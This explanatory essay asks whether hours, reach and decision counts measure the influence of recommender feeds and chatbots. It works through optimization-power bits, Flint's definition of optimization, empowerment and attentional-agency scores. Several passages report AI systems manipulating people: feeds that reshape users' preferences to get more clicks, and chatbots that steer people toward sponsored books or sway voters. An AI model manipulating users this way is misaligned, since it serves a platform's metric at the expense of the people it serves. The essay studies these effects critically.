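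For political opinions, people's willingness to have the conversation may matter more than the chatbot's skill. David Rand, who worked on both the election experiments and the 2025 study of 707 issues, thinks it is hard to get people to engage with a persuasive chatbot, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for evidence that the strong experimental results had carried over to the real world and found none. This could be because persuasive conversations are rare, but a shift of a point or so, spread over millions of private chats, would also be very hard to detect from outside.

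## Whether reach, hours and decision counts measure influence or optimization power

Many people infer from the scale of recommender systems that they must be among the most powerful optimizers in the world. The full argument is that these systems choose what fills billions of hours of human time a day, and that their choices change people in ways that serve the systems' objectives, such as more clicks or more time spent.

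### What a count can support

| Step in the argument | What a count contributes | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| The system handles billions of hours | Nearly everything | Agreement on which hours to include |
| It chooses what fills them | The ranked share of the time | How far users' own follows and searches had already narrowed the choice |
| The choices change people | Nothing | Experiments with a comparison group |
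| The changes serve the objective | Nothing | A stated objective, and evidence that changed people score higher on it |
| It is among the most powerful optimizers | Very little | The same measure applied to rivals, such as television or advertising |

The experiments on feeds support part of the argument, since ranking increases time spent, which is close to what the platforms aim for. Its effects on opinions, such as polarization, may be by-products that neither help nor hinder that aim. If hostility to the other party kept people scrolling, removing hostile posts from X should have reduced the time people spent there, but Piccardi and colleagues found no measurable reduction in their short experiment.

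### The advocates

Vendrov and Nixon write that companies apply "one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world" to clicks, time spent and daily users. As evidence, they cite thousands of engineers, the most advanced machine learning and a significant fraction of the world's computing power. These inputs show that companies try hard to raise the numbers, but not how far they succeed or what happens to users in the process.

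The same essay uses hours to estimate harm by assuming that people's wellbeing while using recommenders is 1% lower than it would be with systems that served them better. Across 100 million user-years, that is a loss of 1 million quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health) every year. With the middle estimate of 9.7 billion hours a day for 2026, the loss would be about 4 million. But Vendrov and Nixon say the true loss could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller. The high estimate of hours for 2026 is only twice the low one, so better counts would remove very little of the uncertainty.

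The mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang made a similar case for YouTube alone. He argued that its algorithm controls the flow of information more than any other, because people watch a billion hours a day and recommendations account for 70% of views. He also suggested that better recommendations could save many lives by countering anti-vaccine propaganda. Measles killed 140,000 people in 2018, and if better information had prevented 10% of those deaths, 14,000 people would have lived. Like the 1% loss of wellbeing, the 10% is an assumption that can't be derived from the number of hours watched.

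Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022) that hundreds of nudges a day, over many days, can greatly change people's beliefs and preferences. He also says that the best way to get clicks is to turn people into people who click more, rather than to show them what they like.

Suppose Ana clicks on 5% of cooking posts and 1% of angry political posts. If the platform shows her 200 political posts instead of cooking posts, it gets 8 fewer clicks. If those posts lead her to click on 10% of political posts, the platform then gains 5 clicks per 100 posts and makes up the loss after another 160. A system that only predicts her next click would keep showing her cooking posts. Only a system that optimizes over a longer period would choose the political posts for this reason, although a short-sighted system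 could still change what she clicks on by accident.

Russell says the algorithms have learned to do this "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", and that the companies keep the facts hidden. In a later statement posted on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, he lists such manipulation among risks that researchers have studied extensively. Both statements can be true, because researchers can study a risk extensively in models without measuring it in users.

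According to the New Statesman, Russell does not think social media algorithms are particularly intelligent, but he believes they have more power over people's "cognitive intake" than any dictator in history. Computing's *Social media* reports that he made a similar comparison in his BBC Reith Lectures. This is plausible as a claim about what people see, and counts of hours and users are good evidence for it. But a dictator also has prisons and an army, and seeing a post does not mean obeying it.

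### Scale without a sign

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay that its evidence of harm was weak. Of the four sources it linked to, two were news articles, one was about what users believed the Facebook algorithm did, and one was about phones reducing cognitive capacity, which could just as easily be caused by email.

Shah also questioned whether scale implies importance. Any change to a system with billions of users will have large effects, but without a specific problem to fix, nobody knows whether they will be good or bad. Suppose a change is equally likely to help or harm each of 2 billion people by the same amount. Its expected benefit is zero, however many people it affects. If the chance of helping rises to 55%, the expected benefit per person is a tenth of the possible effect, and the number of people then matters a great deal.

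Vendrov agreed that the evidence was weak, and a note acknowledging this was added to the essay in October 2021. The essay's main argument was about lessons for aligning more advanced AI, so it did not depend on whether recommenders caused harm. But Vendrov maintained that some changes would probably help even if recommenders were not causing any particular problem. These included ranking by what users would endorse on reflection, letting users say what they want in ordinary language, and opening the systems to researchers.

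Shah replied with ways each could go wrong. For instance, people might use a language interface to look for proof that their opponents are terrible, and become more polarized. The two also disagreed about whether recommenders plan. Vendrov thought recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could carry out complex new sequences of actions toward an objective. Shah thought it was usually more accurate to say that such systems repeat what has worked before.

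Later experiments partly support both of them. Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings reduced polarization, so the sign of a change can sometimes be determined. But users also rated their experience slightly worse, and whether that is a good trade depends on what you want a feed to do.

### Optimization power in bits

The conclusion of the argument from scale is about optimization, which has a more precise definition than influence. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the definition requires an ordering of outcomes from worst to best by the optimizer's own preferences, and the probability of each outcome without any optimization. The power is then

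−log₂(probability of an outcome at least as good without the optimizer)

If a system achieves the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes, the probability of an outcome at least that good is 2/8, or 1/4, so the optimization power is 2 bits.

Suppose Ana scrolls for 40 minutes one evening on a feed ranked to maximize time spent. If she would have scrolled at least that long on one evening in eight with a chronological feed, the ranking exerted 3 bits of optimization power. Compared with a feed of random posts, on which she might have scrolled that long on one evening in a thousand, the ranking exerted about 10 bits. Her scrolling time and the number of ranking decisions are the same in both cases.

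Suppose Ana had a 20% chance of turning down the bad lease without the chatbot's advice. By her preferences, turning it down scores 2.3 bits. But if the chatbot's training rewarded replies that people rate highly, then by its objective we should score her rating of the reply, not what she did about the lease.

Yudkowsky also explains in his essay why adding up decisions can mislead. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their optimization once, while the program had to optimize every game separately. Twitter's ranking software in 2023 could likewise count as one piece of optimization or as 5 billion a day. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, so a system could exert many bits of optimization in one narrow domain without being intelligent, which fits Russell's description of feed algorithms.

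*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) tests several versions of the definition and finds problems with all of them. An ordering does not show how much better one outcome is than another, so the second-best of three equally likely outcomes is worth 0.6 bits whether it is almost perfect or almost the worst. One possible fix is to measure every outcome's value from the worst one. But adding a catastrophe that has no chance of happening can push the score close to zero, because nearly all of the measured value then comes from avoiding the catastrophe.

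In the comments, one reader imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores vastly more bits. The reader adds that a taco is much easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and thinks choosing the right default probabilities is essentially the whole problem.

### Half a percentage point

Suppose a feed raises a person's chance of voting for candidate A from 50% to 50.5%. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier for best-of-n sampling, the size of this shift is:

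0.505 × log₂(0.505/0.5) + 0.495 × log₂(0.495/0.5) ≈ 0.00007 bits

Choosing and ordering ten posts out of 1,500 takes about 105 bits, roughly 1.5 million times as much as raising one voter's chance of choosing candidate A by half a percentage point. Yet the same shift across 100 million voters would give A 500,000 more votes on average and increase A's lead by a million, because those votes would otherwise have gone to the opponent. The half point is a generous assumption, since Facebook's 2010 voting reminder directly raised turnout by about a tenth of a point.

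The number of bits for the whole electorate depends on how voters' choices are related. If all 100 million voted independently, like coin flips, chance would typically move A's total by only about 5,000 votes. A gain of 500,000 would be 100 times that, an improbability of about 7,200 bits. But real voters react to the same scandals and the same economy. If A's share typically varies by 2 percentage points for such reasons, a gain of at least 500,000 votes, or half a point, would happen by chance 40% of the time, an improbability of only 1.3 bits.

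| What changes | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The posts 100 million people see | Ten ordered posts each, from 1,500 equally likely candidates | 10.5 billion |
| A's total | Voters choose independently | 7,200 |
| A's total | A's share typically varies by 2 points | 1.3 |
| Which candidate wins | A's share typically varies by 2 points | 0.03 |

In the last row, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 60%. Most people would consider that the most important change in the table, although it has the fewest bits.

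Bits are not proportional to votes either. For small changes around 50%, the divergence grows with the square of the shift, so a shift from 50% to 55% would move ten times as many votes as a shift to 50.5% but contain a hundred times as many bits. The number of votes a feed moved is therefore better measured directly than in bits.

### Systems that return to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization by robustness instead of improbability. An optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of target states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. For example, a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess still arrives at the same answer if someone overwrites the guess while the program is running. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because it does not tend to return to its old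 orbit after being knocked off course.

A bottle cap keeps water in a small set of places, so it might count as an optimizer by a measure of improbability. It does not count under Flint's definition, because it does not bring spilled water back. Flint's definition also applies to the whole system rather than to one part that acts on the rest. A person needs a liver to earn money, but asking whether the liver is optimizing for money makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

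For a feed, the system includes the ranking software, the users, the people who post and the engineers. If a popular creator quits, other videos fill the gap and viewing time probably recovers. YouTube's watch time also recovered after the company ranked tabloid-style videos lower, although that was a lasting change rather than a single disturbance. The system is also fairly easy to retarget, because engineers can change the weights on likes and comments. Time spent is therefore a plausible target. There is no comparable evidence for political opinions. To show that a feed steers people toward a particular view, researchers would have to find that it brings them back to that view after something else has moved them away.

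A chatbot that answers one question and stops fits the definition poorly. One instructed to persuade fits better, because it can respond to each objection and keep working toward agreement. In ordinary use, the user usually sets the target. If Ana keeps asking follow-up questions until she understands her lease, she and the chatbot together form the optimizing system, and the chatbot's role may resemble the liver's. The definition doesn't depend on hours or the number of users, so the square-root program meets it even if it runs for a fraction of a second and nobody reads the answer.

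### Options instead of results

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the largest amount of information an agent could send from its actions, through the environment, to its own sensors:

empowerment = max I(actions; later sensor readings)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later readings. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent with four buttons that reliably produce four visibly different results has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the buttons do the same thing, it has 1.6 bits, and if it can't observe the results, it has none. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would prefer to own even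 when they have no bottle to open.

Ranking software can arrange posts in an enormous number of ways, but its empowerment also depends on what it can record. If it records only clicks, and no post has more than a 1% chance of getting one, each post provides at most 0.08 bits of information and a feed of 35 posts at most 2.8 bits, however many candidates the software scored. Recording how long people look at each post would raise the limit.

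A chatbot receives written replies, which can vary far more than clicks. But if Ana never tells it what she did about the lease, her decision adds nothing to its empowerment, even though that decision was the most important result of the conversation. Empowerment may help us judge what a system could learn to control, but it is a poor measure of influence. A system can have many options and use none of them, or change someone's life without receiving any sign of it.

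### Four hard cases

Suppose 50 million people listen to a recommended playlist for three hours while they work. That is 150 million person-hours, over 40% of the middle estimate for all conversational AI in the first half of 2026. If they would otherwise have played similar songs, the effect on them is probably slight. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, argue that moral judgments about attention should consider what people attend to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. Hours measure only part of the "how much", and they measure it poorly for background music.

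The same playlist could matter a great deal to musicians, which a measure that covers only listeners would not count. At 45 songs each, the listeners hear 2.25 billion songs in total, so shifting 1% of plays from one group of artists to another moves 22.5 million plays.

One conversation with a chatbot can matter more than all those hours do to any listener. If a man with chest pain chats for ten minutes and decides to see a doctor, which he had only a 25% chance of doing otherwise, that is 2 bits of optimization power. Switching to decaf would also be 2 bits if it had been equally unlikely. The stakes differ, so a measure of influence also has to include the value of the outcome, for example in years of life. It also has to compare the outcome with what would realistically have happened otherwise. If the man's wife would have driven him to the hospital the next morning, the chatbot got him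 care one night sooner, which may or may not have been crucial.

If an agent rewrites a program overnight until it passes 1,000 tests, hours of attention include only the few minutes its owner spends on it. The process is a good example of optimization by Flint's definition, because each failed test leads to another attempt. Random edits are so unlikely to produce a working program that the number of bits measured against that baseline is enormous. But if a programmer would otherwise have finished the program by Friday, the outcome was almost certain anyway, and the agent mainly changed the date and the cost.

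Finally, suppose a billion nudges each move a different person's chance of voting for A by half a percentage point. If all of them favor A, the expected gain is 5 million votes. If their directions are random, the typical net change is about 160 votes. If 51% favor A and 49% go against A, the expected gain is 100,000 votes. Reach, hours and the number of decisions are the same in all three cases, and so is the sum of the individual bits, about 72,000, because a half-point shift has the same divergence in either direction.

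A billion nudges that cancel out in an election result can still add up to more polarization. If they move left-leaning people further left and right-leaning people further right, the vote may stay the same while the two sides grow further apart.

### What the counts are good for

The best argument for using counts is that a tiny effect per person can matter across a large audience, as with Facebook's voting reminder. Counts also set upper limits on influence. An app with 100,000 users cannot directly change 500,000 votes.

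For the same reason, counts are a sensible guide to which platform to study. A researcher who can fund only one experiment, and doesn't know which platform has the larger effect per person, should usually choose the one with more users. This also answers part of Shah's objection, because uncertainty about whether a change helps or harms, though a poor reason to make it everywhere, is a good reason to test it where many people would benefit from the answer.

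Scale also increases optimization power, because larger platforms can run larger experiments, though people who argue from scale rarely mention this. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a test with a million people per group can detect an effect of 0.004 standard deviations, while most academic studies would miss one of 0.03. A company that finds 100 changes that each add 0.1% to time spent can combine them for a gain of about 10%, if the effects multiply. Russell's estimate of trillions of clicks, swipes and likes a week is therefore relevant as a measure of how much feedback platforms receive. Chatbot companies with hundreds of millions of users have the same advantage.

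This makes platforms better at raising whatever they measure and choose to raise. Time spent shows up in their logs within hours, but whether someone has become lonelier or better informed usually does not. Scale alone therefore does not make a company good at changing people's loneliness or knowledge on purpose.

### What a better measure needs

A measure of influence needs a baseline, an outcome, an effect size and the correlation of effects across users. The statement "This feed receives a billion hours a day" includes none of these. An example of such a measure is "Compared with a chronological feed, this ranking raises support for A by 0.1 points among 100 million voters, mostly in the same direction."

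The most important difference between feeds and chatbots may be how correlated their effects are across users. A personalized feed can push different people in different directions, while a popular chatbot may give much the same answer to everyone who asks the same question. If 10 million people ask a chatbot about a vitamin and all get the same bad advice, the errors add up. If each had asked a friend instead, the errors would have varied. A feed can also have correlated effects if its ranking formula favors one kind of post for everybody.

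Researchers have proposed measures based on what people want instead of hours. The attentional agency framework of Wojtowicz and colleagues has two scores, each between 0 and 1. Pull is the value a platform delivers to a user, divided by the most it could deliver with its current technology and knowledge of the user's preferences. Push is the same ratio for someone who wants the user's attention, such as an advertiser.

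Suppose an app has room for one item. A friend's post is worth 10 to Ana and 2 to an advertiser, and an ad is worth 4 to Ana and 10 to the advertiser. If the app shows the post, pull is 1 and push is 0.2. If it shows the ad, pull is 0.4 and push is 1. These scores are the same whether Ana uses the app for a minute or an hour, so by this measure a small service could give its users more influence than a large one.

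The framework also applies to chatbots. In 2024, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that it was still undetermined, on most platforms, who was seeking attention through AI assistants. Since then, OpenAI has started selling ads, and Salvi and colleagues have shown that a chatbot can steer people toward sponsored books.

Both scores rely on preferences that platforms infer from behavior, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that these can differ from people's wellbeing, for example in addiction. If Russell is right that feeds change what people want, there is a more serious problem, because the framework measures how well a platform serves Ana's current preferences but not how the platform changed them. A feed that taught her to want angry posts and then supplied them would have a high pull score.

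Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study the power that people keep when they use an AI system. They compare a person's empowerment with how well the person can attain goals and how much an observer could learn about those goals from what happens. A remote control with a thousand settings for the menu's color gives a viewer plenty of empowerment but little help in finding a film. If someone scrambled its channel buttons so that each brought up the wrong channel, an observer who knew the scrambling could still work out which channel the viewer wanted, but the viewer would never get it.

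They therefore conclude that only measuring attainment can provide guarantees for users. In simulations of random environments, the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure that compares how often people achieve their goals with how often they would by chance. If users succeed 60% of the time and chance would give 10%, the divergence between the two rates is about 1.1 bits. Companies could calculate this from interaction logs if they could tell what people were trying to do. Goals are easier to identify for a chatbot, whose users usually state their request, than for a feed that people open out of boredom. The measure could fall while hours rise, for instance if a redesigned app made people scroll for twenty minutes and give up before finding the post they came for.
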